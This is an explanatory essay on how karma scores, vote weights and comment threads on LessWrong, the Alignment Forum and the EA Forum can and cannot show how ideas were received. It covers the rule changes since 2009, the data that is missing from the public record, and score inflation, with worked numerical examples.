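# Karma scores, votes and comment threads as evidence of how ideas were received on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum

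## What the forums record and what a historian wants to know

LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) are linked discussion websites where much of the debate about the safety of artificial intelligence has taken place. LessWrong, the oldest, opened in 2009. Readers vote on posts and comments, and each one's score is the net total of its votes. People who describe what these communities once believed often cite the scores. They take a high score as a sign that readers welcomed an idea, and a low score as a sign that readers ignored or disliked it.

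An anonymous commenter made an argument of this kind on LessWrong in April 2022, in a thread titled *Convince me that humanity is as doomed by AGI as Yudkowsky* and others believe. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can; Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and is a leading pessimist about AI.) The commenter complained that voting pulls people towards conformity, and that users get further on the site by promoting worries about AI risk than by dismissing them. Another user replied with the counterexample of a post against such worries that had more than three times the score of anything else from the same day.

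In that post, *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2022) offered to bet up to $1,000 against the idea that dangerously capable AI might be three to seven years away. They bet that no more than one of seven listed events would happen by the start of 2026, at even odds, and by the start of 2030, at 3:1 in their own favour. The events included an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a billion-dollar training run and a robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away. They were replying to a pseudonymous post from the day before, *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022), which put the chance of such a short timeline above 30 percent. Its author withdrew the call for an alarm on 10 April.

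The counterexample's arithmetic roughly holds. The bet offer now stands at about 198 points and the next post of that date at 71, a ratio a little under three. It is harder to say what follows from it:

- The bet was about when AGI would come, and a person can expect it late and still fear it. One of the two bettors also wrote in the comments that they had meant the post as a bet and not as an argument.
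- The alarm post did well too, and stands at 115. A different sceptical post from the same day as the bet, which played down one standard part of the case for AI risk, stands at 0.
- In the thread where the dispute took place, a doubter's answer drew downvotes. Users told the doubter that they objected to a rule about trusting only people with credentials, and that they would not have downvoted a better-argued doubt.
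- A reader of the bet offer complained that moderators had put it on the site's front page and had not done the same for the alarm post, which won it extra votes and perhaps an appearance of more support than it had.

Somebody also joked that LessWrong had been paying people for votes the other week. It had, through an April Fools' scheme that ended the day before the bet appeared.

### The three forums

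LessWrong is a community blog about human reasoning. According to LessWrong's *FAQ* (2019), Yudkowsky and others began writing on a group blog called Overcoming Bias in 2006, and in 2009 he moved to the new site and seeded it with daily essays, later known as the Sequences. He had co-founded the organisation now named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety, and his essays drew readers who cared about both reasoning and AI. Anyone can open an account, post and vote. Maxwell's *FAQ* told new users that the first version of the site ran on the code of Reddit, the link-sharing site. The arrows for voting up and down also came from Reddit.

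The AI Alignment Forum is narrower and more technical. "Alignment" is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. The forum replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015. The beta version opened on 10 July 2018 and the full site launched on 29 October 2018, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), Oliver Habryka, then LessWrong's lead developer, described it as a hub for technical research that would also make it easier for newcomers to start. The same team built both sites. By the forum's third anniversary, several hundred researchers had written about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, according to its *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021).

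The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out from evidence how to do the most good. Many of them came to see AI as one of the largest problems to work on. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the site, which has used a modified version of LessWrong's software since late 2018. Its posts go back at least to 2014, the first year counted in FJehn's *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy* (2021). Funders and heads of organisations read the forum, so people look there for evidence of what guided the movement's funding. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, for example, a participant asks readers to check his memory that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, and effective altruists generally held badly mistaken views about when AGI would arrive, and that those views controlled grants.

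One text can appear on more than one of these sites, and its scores can differ a good deal between them, so a historian who reports a score has to name the site. Every Alignment Forum post also goes up on LessWrong, where it shows two scores, one from LessWrong's voters and one from those with a vote on the Alignment Forum. A vote on the LessWrong copy changes both scores if the voter has a vote on both sites. Authors with 100 points of user karma on LessWrong can copy a post between LessWrong and the EA Forum, which keeps its own comment section for the copy. The 2023 post *AGI rising*, for example, has 68 points on the EA Forum and 23 on LessWrong.

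These archives matter more than those of most discussion boards because the founders wanted them to serve the purpose of a scholarly press. They wrote, in a passage the EA Forum reproduces, that twenty years earlier they might have put their effort into a journal or a conference, but that they expected an online forum to provide faster and fuller peer review. For many ideas in the field, the record therefore consists of a post, its comment thread and a karma score, with no referee's report or editor's letter.

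### How a post gets its score

A post is an essay, question or announcement published under its author's name or pseudonym. Readers comment below it and reply to one another in branching threads. They can upvote or downvote any post or comment, clicking the button for a normal vote or holding it down for a strong vote, which counts for more. On LessWrong and the EA Forum, the weight of a vote also depends on the voter's standing.

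The score is upvote points minus downvote points. In the EA Forum's example, a post receives one upvote worth 1 point, three strong upvotes worth 2 points each and one downvote worth 1 point. Its score is 1 + 6 − 1 = 6, from five votes. Comments now have a separate agreement vote, which does not affect the score.

Both sites use the word "karma" for this number and also for user karma, the running total a person earns from other people's votes on everything he or she has written. User karma accumulates over years, so someone who writes many modest comments can have a lot of it. It provides little evidence of how readers received any single idea, and it matters to the history of an idea mainly because it determines how much that person's own votes count.

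A net score also hides disagreement among voters. *Forum karma overrates some posts* compares a post with 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes to one with 20 upvotes and no downvotes. If all votes have equal weight, both posts score 20. Readers can hover over the score to see the number of votes and, if the weights are equal, calculate the upvotes by adding that number to the score and halving the result. For the first post, this gives (80 + 20) / 2 = 50. The formula doesn't work when votes have unequal weights. For the EA Forum's example, it gives (5 + 6) / 2 = 5.5 upvotes, which is impossible.

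### Four meanings of "well received"

"Reception" covers at least four things that somebody might want to read off a score:

- attention: people read the post;
- approval: they were glad that somebody had posted it;
- agreement: they thought that what it claimed was true;
- lasting regard: they still valued it years later.

In this invented example, a post gets little attention, high approval, little agreement and high lasting regard. A user posts an argument on a holiday weekend that a popular plan for controlling an AI cannot work. Only 150 people open it, a tenth of the usual number. Twelve of them vote, all upwards, because nobody had written out the plan's assumptions before. Nearly all twelve also think that the argument contains a mistake and that the plan is fine. Five years later, researchers constantly link to the post as the first place the assumptions were written down, but they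 still reject its conclusion. The page shows a score of 20, and a reader cannot tell from it whether this happened or whether 2,000 people opened the post and most were indifferent.

The bet offer is a similar case in some ways. The alarm post's author praised it as constructive and in the same comment offered to take the other side at even odds, approving of the offer without agreeing with it. Another commenter called the post weak but added that this did not mean they disagreed. As for lasting regard, Barnett conceded the bet in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, and one of them wrote that it had been a really bad bet to make. Three years after the alarm post, a commenter wrote under it that the alarm had been right and the pushback wrong. None of this explains why the typical upvoter voted as they did in April 2022. The user who cited the score was using it to show that the site's readers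 treat doubters fairly, and approval might be enough for that. But the score would have to measure agreement to show that many readers shared the doubt.

The attention a post gets also depends partly on its score. LessWrong orders recent posts by a formula that combines age with score, so higher-scoring posts stay near the top for longer. Moderators also decide which posts count as front-page material, which everyone sees by default, and each week they pick about three to send to a mailing list that had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. A high score can therefore be both a result and a cause of many people seeing a post.

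### What an outsider can see

Any visitor to the forums can read a post and see its date, score, number of votes, author's user name and full comment thread. Programs can request data through the sites' public query interface. The *GraphQL tutorial for LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum* gives a sample request that returns the score, vote count, comment count and date for the top 50 posts. LessWrong now also serves most of its pages in a plain-text format for AI agents.

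According to the tutorial, the interface makes it hard or impossible to find every comment in which one user replied to another, or to sort posts by a combination of score and vote count. FJehn found that a request stopped at 5,000 posts, about the size of the whole EA Forum in 2021, and a commenter suggested requesting posts one year at a time. FJehn was able to compare upvotes with downvotes, so a determined researcher could at that time learn more about divided opinion than the page displayed. LessWrong's moderators also reject some posts by new users. A separate section keeps these posts, but their low scores or lack of votes don't show how ordinary readers would have received them.

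Three things are missing from the public data: who voted, when each vote came in, and how many people opened the page.

When FJehn queried the interface for view counts, the fields came back empty. Habryka explained in the comments that only administrators could see them. When asked why, he wrote that he was "worried about goodharting effects", a reference to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. He expected authors to treat views as a sign of quality and start writing to get them. He had seen the numbers and was confident that they were a poor sign of quality. He thought that even slight but steady pressure towards much-viewed posts would destroy a lot of the forums' value.

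That policy is reasonable for an active forum, but it leaves historians without a count of how many people viewed a post. Another commenter on FJehn's post had proposed dividing the number of upvoters by the number of viewers, which would distinguish a post that few people saw from one that many saw and few liked. FJehn had begun by wondering whether an old post's low score meant that readers got nothing from it or only that fewer people were around to vote. The comment count is a partial substitute for the view count, since people who comment have presumably read something, but a short quarrel can produce more comments than a long and useful post.

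Only moderators can see who cast each vote, and they rarely look. A member of LessWrong's team wrote that they do so only after several team members agree that a situation warrants it, and that usually one of them then examines the votes and reports back to the rest. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a high score came from AI researchers, newcomers or the author's friends.

The missing vote dates matter most for claims about a particular moment, because today's score includes votes cast long after publication. One of FJehn's commenters thought that without the timing of votes, it might be close to impossible to understand how a post was received at the time. For example, one of the two bettors recalled that the alarm post of April 2022 had about 140 points before they wrote their reply, and it now has 115. Readers may have turned against it within hours of seeing the bet, after the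 post's author retracted it, or at any time in the years since. Nobody can tell which from the public record.

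## How the voting rules changed

Although the dates of individual votes are not public, the forums' developers announced most changes to the voting rules. The announcements matter because a vote from 2010 often counts for less than one from 2020. The main changes were these:

| Date | Site | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2009 | LessWrong | Authors stop voting for their own posts and comments |
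| September 2017 | LessWrong | A rebuilt site opens, with votes weighted by user karma |
| June 2018 | LessWrong | Voters get a choice between a normal and a strong vote |
| 1 July 2018 | LessWrong | An author's automatic vote on a comment becomes a normal vote |
| October 2018 | Alignment Forum | The full site launches with a separate score |
| November 2018 | EA Forum | The site moves to LessWrong's software and weighted votes |
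| February 2020 | LessWrong | The largest normal vote falls from 3 points to 2 |
| June 2022 | LessWrong | Comments get a separate agreement vote |
| September 2022 | EA Forum | Comments get a separate agreement vote |

### One vote, one point

On the first version of LessWrong, an upvote added one point to a score and a downvote removed one, no matter who voted. The first EA Forum had the same rule. In *Minor updates*, a notice to that forum's early users, the organisers explained that a user's karma was the upvotes on their comments minus the downvotes. Users needed 30 karma points to publish a post without first sending in a draft.

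In LessWrong's first weeks, the site automatically gave each new post and comment an upvote from its own author, so scores started at 1. Yudkowsky (2009) announced in *Zero-based karma coming through*, on 8 April, that this would stop and that authors would no longer be able to vote for themselves. The change applied only to new posts and comments. One reader suggested a short database command to subtract a point from everything older. Yudkowsky replied that some people had been deliberately withholding their own vote to test the system, and a developer thought the correction was possible but probably not worth making. A comment from March 2009 with a score of 1 and one from May with a score of 0 may therefore both have received no votes from other users.

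The developers also limited downvotes at about the same time, to stop people from registering an account and voting down everything they could find. At first, users could cast only as many downvotes as they had points of karma. Some users ran into the limit unexpectedly, so the developers raised it to four times user karma. Upvotes had no limit, so a reader who had never written anything could upvote a post but not downvote it. One commenter objected that the rule implied nobody wanted to know when such readers thought a post was poor. Early scores therefore leave out some dislike, though nobody has measured how much.

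### Weighted votes

On 20 September 2017 a rebuilt LessWrong opened for public testing. Vaniver (2017) wrote in *LW 2.0 open beta live* that users with more than a thousand points of user karma would vote on whether the rebuilt site should replace the old one. On the new site, votes from users with more karma counted for more.

At this stage every vote counted at the voter's full weight. People discussing the system in 2018 mentioned weights of about 4 to 7 points. One of them already had a weight of 5 after a few months on the site and found this odd. She also complained that she could not tell from a score of 100 how many people had liked a post, and guessed between 20 and 50.

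For a while, a newcomer who had taken part in the test also had a stronger vote than a veteran who had skipped it, because the developers had not yet imported user karma from the old site. This was the opposite of what the weighting was meant to do, and the developers fixed it with a later import.

The team had a more elaborate scheme in mind, called Eigenkarma, in which the weight of a person's vote would depend on how much other trusted people trusted them. In the discussion of *LW 2.0 Strategic Overview*, a commenter urged the developers to start the chain of trust from a few named accounts, because otherwise anyone could gain influence by creating fake ones. LessWrong instead bases the weight of a vote only on the voter's total karma.

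### Normal and strong votes

In June 2018 the developers introduced the choice between a normal and a strong vote. They had considered a standard logarithmic scale for the weights but ended up choosing numbers that felt right to them. For most of the scale, a voter needs roughly twice as much user karma to gain one more point of strong-vote weight. jimrandomh, one of LessWrong's developers, lists the current values:

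| User karma of at least | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 11 |
| 75,000 | 2 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 175,000 | 2 | 14 |
| 250,000 | 2 | 15 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Other published versions differ slightly. The announcement of the test version gave 15 as the largest strong vote. Until February 2020, normal votes also had a third level, worth 3 points, for users with at least 25,000 karma. Old copies of the table and the code still show it. Anyone reconstructing a score from 2019 needs the older version, although few users had enough karma for the difference to matter.

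Users could cast as many strong votes as they liked. The developers hoped that good faith and the slight nuisance of holding down a button would keep people from using them for everything. Some users objected that this would give extra influence to people who used strong votes freely anyway. *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018) mentioned a plan to make a user's strong votes weaker the more of them they cast, but the current table does not include this reduction.

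The same update changed how much authors contribute to their own scores. The rebuilt site had brought back the automatic self-vote, and after the June change it was a strong vote. A user pointed out that because most comments get few votes, a typical comment's score depended more on who wrote it than on what anyone else thought. From 1 July, the automatic vote was normal on comments but stayed strong on posts. Under the table above, a post by someone with 10,000 user karma starts at 9, and a newcomer's post starts at 1.

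An author's vote on their own post hardly matters if the post is popular, but it can make up most of a score of 5 or 12, which people sometimes cite as evidence that an idea was ignored. Correcting for self-votes is awkward because authors can withdraw their vote, or withdraw it and cast it again years later, when it carries more weight. Recasting it changes the post's score but adds nothing to the author's user karma. A programmer who tried to subtract self-votes from old scores had to approximate, partly because he couldn't find a complete timeline of the rules.

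The new LessWrong also showed readers less about disagreement. On the old site, people could check what percentage of the votes on a post or comment were upvotes. Since 2018 the site has shown only the total number of votes. One developer had briefly tried a display that listed each type of vote and found it upsetting to see the downvotes. Another user remembered that the old percentages had made them look for bad people to fight.

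### The EA Forum follows

The EA Forum needed new software in 2018 because the company that hosted the old site was going to stop maintaining it at the end of the year. The Centre for Effective Altruism chose LessWrong's code and adopted its vote weights, including the third level for normal votes. When the Centre published the plan, no Forum user had enough karma for a normal vote above 2 points or a strong vote above 8. The staff argued that people who had contributed more should have more say in what counted as good content. They also listed the risk that the system would be more "elitist", and users have argued about it since.

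The move in November 2018 changed how scores affected a post's visibility, as well as how the site calculated them. The old EA Forum listed posts purely by date, so a high score didn't keep a post at the top of the page. The new front page ranked posts partly by score, as LessWrong's does, so early upvotes could now bring in later ones. In this respect, scores from before that month are slightly better evidence of what readers thought, although fewer people were voting.

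### The same twenty voters under different rules

Suppose that twenty people upvote a post. Ten are new users, six have 1,000 points of user karma and four have 10,000. Leaving out the author's own vote, the score depends on the rule and on how many of them hold the button down:

| Rule | Ten new users | Six with 1,000 | Four with 10,000 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First LessWrong: one point each | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 |
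| Weighted, all normal votes | 10 | 12 | 8 | 30 |
| Weighted, only the last four vote strongly | 10 | 12 | 36 | 58 |
| Weighted, everyone votes strongly | 10 | 36 | 36 | 82 |

The same people approve of the same post in every row. In the third row, four of the twenty people provide 36 of the 58 points.

Weights matter even more when voters disagree. If the four users with 10,000 points strongly downvote the post and the other sixteen cast normal upvotes, the score is 10 + 12 − 36 = −14. The old rule would have given 16 − 4 = 12. A historian who saw the −14 might conclude that readers rejected the idea, although 16 of the 20 voters upvoted the post.

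It is unclear how often anything like this happens. One long-standing user with a lot of karma wrote that he almost never cast strong votes, and he thought from looking at scores that others in his position did the same. If he was right, 30 is a more typical result than 58.

No normal vote on LessWrong has been worth more than 2 points since February 2020, so if a later post's score is more than twice its number of votes, at least one vote must have been strong. That vote may be the author's own. A lower ratio doesn't rule out strong votes, because downvotes and new users' one-point votes reduce it.

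### What happened to votes already cast

LessWrong's developers originally planned to apply the new weights to old votes. In 2018 they announced that, after testing, they would turn old upvotes into normal votes at each voter's current weight, so that old posts would not have strangely low scores. Voters would then be able to upgrade particular votes to strong ones.

LessWrong and the EA Forum do not appear to have re-weighted their old votes. In the LessWrong thread *What past highly upvoted posts are overrated today*, from around 2020, a user explained that newer posts had higher scores because everyone's vote had once been worth 1 point, and suggested backdating the weights at some point. On the EA Forum, a commenter on FJehn's analysis of karma wrote in 2021 that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever re-weighted the old votes. He had noticed that old comments often had a score equal to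 their number of votes, such as 13 points from 13 votes, and he could not remember seeing this on anything recent.

His observation gives a way to check individual posts and comments. If one from before the relaunch has 13 points from 13 votes, almost certainly every vote was a one-point upvote and the score is still on the old scale.

Old posts remain open to voting, however, and new votes on them count at the new weights. When LessWrong's developers were testing strong votes, a user asked them to freeze the scores of everything imported from the old site, because one opinionated visitor to the archive could now outweigh many of the original voters, but the scores were not frozen. For example, a post that received 40 upvotes in 2011 and ten normal upvotes in 2021 from people with 1,000 points of user karma would show a score of 60 from 50 votes. The ten later voters, a fifth of the total,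 would account for a third of the points.

### Points for the author

Some changes affected user karma but not post scores. The most important one on the old LessWrong gave authors ten karma points for each upvote on a post in the site's main section and took away ten for each downvote. Votes on anything else changed the author's karma by one point. Each vote on a main-section post still changed its displayed score by only one.

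One new author had written two main posts, with scores of 7 and 9, and a handful of comments with scores of 0. His user karma was 160 (70 + 90), because each point on a main post counted as ten.

The reasoning was that a post takes more effort than a comment. When a developer announced the rule, a user replied that a factor of ten was too dramatic and that two or three would be enough, since posts attract more votes anyway. The first EA Forum used the same factor. Years later, a user there suspected that it had made people less willing to post, because an unpopular post could lose its author so much karma.

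LessWrong kept this credit after moving to the new software. When its developers imported user karma from the old site, they again counted ten points for each vote on a main post. The EA Forum's staff also kept the credit at first, but later decided to simplify and recalculated everyone's user karma without it. One prolific author's karma fell from around 12,000 points.

The credit never appeared in any post's score, but it still affects scores on LessWrong indirectly, because a user's karma sets the weight of their votes. An author whose main posts had earned 900 net upvotes by 2017, and who had done nothing else on the site, would have started on the new site with 9,000 points. Under the current table, that gives a normal vote worth 2 and a strong vote worth 8. Without the tenfold credit, those votes would be worth 1 and 5. LessWrong's rule therefore gave people who had written main posts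 before 2018 extra influence over later scores, compared with people who had mostly written comments.

### Essays older than voting

Eliezer Yudkowsky published most of his early essays on Overcoming Bias, which had no voting. The essays moved to LessWrong when it opened, so all their votes came after they were first published, in some cases years after. A commenter pointed this out under *Eliezer passes 100000 karma points* and was sure the essays would have scored far higher if they had been new when people could vote on them.

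The post's author had been puzzled that a simple piece of his own had 34 upvotes, more than nearly all of Yudkowsky's early essays, including *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, which he considered brilliant. He attributed this to the community being smaller in the early days. That may be part of the reason, but essays from Overcoming Bias have no original score to compare. Their current scores come from people who found them later, often because somebody had told them the essays were important.

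We have to rely on comments to learn how the first readers of these essays reacted, and those were filtered too. Another user in the same discussion recalled that Yudkowsky moderated the comments on his own essays, and that Robin Hanson, the economist who wrote alongside him, moderated his more strictly.

The EA Forum also has some older material, because its first version took over articles from an earlier blog and redirected the old addresses to the new pages. The forum scores on these articles presumably reflect only votes cast after the move.

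### Agreement votes and reactions

Until 2022, readers could show agreement with a comment only by replying or using the ordinary vote. LessWrong's team tested a second vote, for agreement, on more than fifteen threads, then turned it on for all new comment threads in June 2022. The EA Forum did the same in September. Its staff promised to review the feature in October but expected to keep it.

Agreement votes don't add to the author's user karma or affect the order in which comments appear. The score starts at zero because authors aren't counted as agreeing with their own comments by default, though they can add that vote. Agreement votes can be normal or strong, and their weight depends on the voter's karma. A few days after the launch, one user was baffled by a comment with an agreement score of −10 from a single vote. A large agreement score can therefore come from one strong vote by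 a high-karma user or ten normal votes by new users. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, addresses this by showing how many people agreed and disagreed, for example 10:1.

Three limits on this record are easy to overlook:

- Posts have no agreement vote of this kind, although users asked for one soon after it arrived on comments.
- Threads from before the change have no agreement numbers, and the absence of one tells a historian nothing about whether readers agreed.
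- Some comments written after the change lacked the vote too. Users had noticed that it was missing on new comments in older "shortform" threads, where people collect their brief notes.

LessWrong has since added reactions, which are small labelled icons that readers can attach to comments. They have no effect on the score.

### The Alignment Forum's second score

On LessWrong, a post's Alignment Forum score appears next to an omega sign. It differs from the LessWrong score partly because fewer people's votes count toward it, and partly because a person's vote can have a different weight in each.

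When the Alignment Forum launched in 2018, it had between 50 and 100 members, mostly researchers at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, together with their collaborators. Other people can also vote and earn user karma there once a member or moderator has promoted one of their LessWrong posts or comments to the Alignment Forum.

The Alignment Forum weights votes by the karma each voter has earned there. A strong upvote from someone with 10,000 karma on LessWrong and 150 on the Alignment Forum adds 9 points to a post's LessWrong score. If both sites use the same table of weights, it adds 3 points to the post's Alignment Forum score.

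Subtracting a post's Alignment Forum score from its LessWrong score therefore doesn't show what everyone else on LessWrong thought. If a post has 80 points on LessWrong and 30 on the Alignment Forum, the remaining 50 do not all come from people outside the Alignment Forum, because the forum's voters also contributed to the 80, in amounts that depend on their LessWrong karma.

The Alignment Forum score, the smaller of the two, is probably closer to expert opinion than the LessWrong score is, but the moderators never meant membership to cover everybody in the field. They compared membership to being a curator and wrote that they almost never invited anyone without a long record of alignment work that they thought was good. One researcher, who had published a conference paper on AI safety and co-written a post for the forum, asked whether this was enough. The moderators replied that it was not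 yet, and added that they might have a blind spot about the researcher's subject, making the workings of AI systems transparent. An Alignment Forum score for a post on that subject would have lacked votes from some of the people best able to judge it.

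## Rising scores and votes cast years later

Heavier votes are one of several reasons why recent posts tend to have higher scores than old ones. The forums' readerships have also grown and shrunk, and people can still vote on posts from 2009. Scores on a post from 2012 and one from 2022 are on different scales, and the older post has had ten more years to collect votes.

### Four parts of a score

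Multiplying four numbers gives a post's score:

score = readers × share who vote × average vote weight × balance

The balance is upvote points minus downvote points, divided by the total of both. It is 1 if every vote is an upvote and 0 if upvote and downvote points are equal.

Suppose that 1,000 people read a post and 4 percent of them vote, 36 up and 4 down, at one point each. The balance is (36 − 4) / 40 = 0.8, and the score is 1,000 × 0.04 × 1 × 0.8 = 32. Here is what happens to the same post under other conditions:

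| Change | Votes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 up, 4 down | 32 |
| Twice as many readers | 72 up, 8 down | 64 |
| 6 percent of readers vote | 54 up, 6 down | 48 |
| Votes average 2 points | 36 up, 4 down | 64 |
| People who dislike the post don't vote | 36 up | 36 |
| All four at once | 108 up | 216 |

The last score is nearly seven times the first, and no reader likes the post any better.

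The number of readers and the share who vote can move in opposite directions. Sarah reported in *Data from the 2023 EA Forum user survey* that about half of the EA Forum's traffic came from people who weren't logged in and so couldn't vote. About 4,500 people logged in each month, and 13,700 did so at some point in the year to September 2023. The Forum's team estimated that it had 20,000 to 30,000 users in total. A post that a newspaper links to may gain thousands of readers but hardly any votes.

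Voting habits are harder to measure, but one LessWrong user had something close to a controlled test. LessWrong used to run a yearly reader survey, and people who had filled it in would leave a comment saying so. This user left the same sort of comment every year and noticed that it earned less karma each time. The comments are unlikely to have got worse, so either fewer people were seeing them or those who did were voting less.

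A commenter on *Sort forum posts by*, a 2022 proposal for a new way to order the EA Forum's archive, illustrated the average weight of a vote with a recent post by William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders. The post had more than 500 points from only 250 voters, who could have given it at most 250 points under the 2014 rules. The commenter worried that people who didn't know the system would overestimate how many readers the post had reached.

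A change in the balance of upvotes and downvotes is the easiest kind of change to mistake for a change of opinion. For example, the old LessWrong capped downvotes, which made some posts look better liked than they were.

### Traffic and average scores

None of these parts has risen steadily. Google Analytics recorded 52.2 million page views and 19.7 million visits on LessWrong between 26 February 2009 and 3 January 2017. Traffic began a general decline in early 2012 and picked up only at the very end of that period, when some users were trying to revive the site.

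Voting also declined. A user's tally of LessWrong's Discussion section, which held the less formal posts, showed that the number of posts and the total karma per month had both been falling since 2011. The average score per post stayed fairly steady because votes and posts declined together. The tally left out every post with a score of 0 or below, so an increase in badly received posts would not have lowered its average.

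Users argued about whether people had stopped visiting or had only stopped voting. The traffic figures suggest that visits fell, but they cover the whole site, and many visitors were reading the Sequences or other old material and may never have looked at the newest posts. For this reason, one commenter had asked for separate figures on visits to the Discussion page. Still, there is little sign of score inflation on LessWrong in these years, and anyone who assumes that scores rose steadily from 2009 to the present will adjust 2015 scores in the wrong direction.

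After the site's relaunch, its developers made their own graphs and warned that the rise in karma was mostly inflation from the new vote weights and didn't mean much. Another graph, of karma divided by number of comments, had an obvious jump at the same point, which a developer attributed to heavier votes and the return of automatic self-votes. He suggested using the number of votes instead of the score. This removes the effect of the weights but counts a downvote the same as an upvote.

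FJehn calculated the average score on the EA Forum for each month from 2014 to March 2021. It rose steadily and then levelled off for about the last two years. AGB, a long-standing user, thought that the new vote weights explained a sharp rise around December 2018. The average levelled off as the number of posts grew, with more than three times as many in 2020 as in 2018. FJehn attributed the levelling off to the Forum getting both more very good posts and more unremarkable ones. The figures would look much the same if the readership had grown but the number of posts had grown faster, leaving fewer votes for each post.

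A pseudonymous user called JWS later collected monthly totals from September 2014 to June 2023. Votes, comments and total score stayed roughly level until the end of 2018, then rose slowly, then quickly, and peaked in November 2022. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that month, and effective altruism lost one of its largest donors. Activity fell in the first half of 2023. JWS's follow-up, *EA EDA* (2024), found that posts and comments continued to decline over the rest of the year, with occasional bursts around controversies.

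JWS added up points for the whole site, so the series doesn't show how a typical post did, but it does show that the Forum's heaviest voting happened during a crisis. A post from that month had an unusually large and agitated audience, so its high score is weak evidence that the community liked it. JWS gave a similar warning about average scores for different topics, which he thought measured engagement more than reception.

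### The top posts of 2020 and 2022

On 23 April 2020 Matthew Barnett, who two years later offered the bet on AGI timelines, posted the question *How much karma will the top LessWrong post in 2020 have?* on the forecasting site Metaculus (Barnett, 2020). Forty-six people made predictions, and their combined forecast was 265. The question resolved at 310 on 1 January 2021.

The top post of 2022 was Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a catalogue of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. In December 2023 it had 870 points, 2.8 times the 2020 figure. That difference alone doesn't show that LessWrong received Yudkowsky's pessimism much more favorably than any post two years earlier.

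Part of the difference comes from how long the posts had been up when their scores were recorded. The 310 was recorded on 1 January 2021, when the posts of 2020 had been up for at most twelve months and some for only days. "AGI Ruin" had been up for eighteen months. Copies of GreaterWrong's lists for 2020 and 2022 from April 2025 allow a fairer comparison. By then the leading post of 2020, "Pain is not the unit of Effort", had 562 points and "AGI Ruin" had 929, which lowers the ratio from 2.8 to 1.65.

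The rest of the two lists accounts for most of what remains:

| Rank within the year | 2020 | 2022 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 562 | 929 | 1.65 |
| 10th | 276 | 442 | 1.60 |
| 25th | 210 | 354 | 1.69 |
| 50th | 176 | 261 | 1.48 |

At every rank among the popular posts, the 2022 post scored about one and a half times as high as the 2020 post. "AGI Ruin" outscored the top post of 2020 by roughly as much as any top post of 2022 would have. A score of 310 ranks sixth in 2020 and thirty-fourth in 2022.

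"AGI Ruin" was still the year's highest-scoring post, with 929 points and 708 comments. "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", a reply by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, came second with 898 points. The score of "AGI Ruin" alone doesn't show that LessWrong shared Yudkowsky's outlook, because a post that disputes parts of it did almost as well.

Barnett's question also gives a minimum for late votes. If no post from 2020 had more than 310 points when the question resolved, "Pain is not the unit of Effort" has gained at least 252 since, or 45 percent of its current score. It was published on 24 November, about five weeks before the scores were read on 1 January. On the same assumption, "100 Tips for a Better Life", published on 22 December, has gained at least 144 of its current 454 points.

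### Four corrections applied to one post

To correct for score inflation, FJehn divided each post's score by the average for the month in which it appeared. Helen Toner's *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)*, from October 2014, ranked first among all posts from 2014 to March 2021. She argued that people should think of effective altruism as a question about how to do the most good rather than a fixed set of answers. Most of the other posts in FJehn's top fifteen were from 2020 and 2021, but three were from 2015.

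A copy of GreaterWrong's archive page for October 2014, taken in May 2025, lists 42 EA Forum posts, with 1,043 points between them. Toner's has 287. Seventeen of the 42 are notices of meetups, almost all with a score of 0. The results depend on whether they count:

| Correction | All 42 posts | Without meetup notices |
|---|---|---|
| Score divided by the month's mean | 11.6 | 6.9 |
| Standard deviations above the mean | 3.8 | 2.9 |
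| Rank within the month | 2nd of 42 | 2nd of 25 |
| EA Forum's inflation-adjusted sort | 11.6 | 6.9 |

**Dividing by the mean** assumes that if twice as many people are voting, every post's score doubles. For Toner's post, the mean is 1,043 / 42 = 24.8 and the result is 287 / 24.8 = 11.6. Removing the meetup notices raises the mean to 41.6 and cuts the result by two fifths, although nobody's opinion of the post has changed. Other posts therefore get higher results in months with many event announcements.

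The mean also depends on very few posts. The three most popular posts of October 2014 have 74 percent of the month's points, and the median post has 5. One of the three is Nate Soares's "On Caring", with 329. It scores higher than Toner's post on every measure in the table, yet it is missing from FJehn's top fifteen. It may have gained most of its points since 2021, or FJehn's query, which stopped at 5,000 posts, may have missed it. Someone may also have added it to the Forum later under its original date. The Forum lists one post under 1972, so its dates aren't always reliable. Without "On Caring", the month's mean would be 17.4, and Toner's result would be 16.5 instead of 11.6.

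Josh Jacobson, a commenter on FJehn's post, suggested using standard deviations, which measure the spread of scores. He expected that the spread had changed over time as well as the average, so a score ten times the mean might be remarkable in one month and fairly common in another. The standard deviation for October 2014 is about 68 points, which puts Toner's post (287 − 24.8) / 68 = 3.8 standard deviations above the mean.

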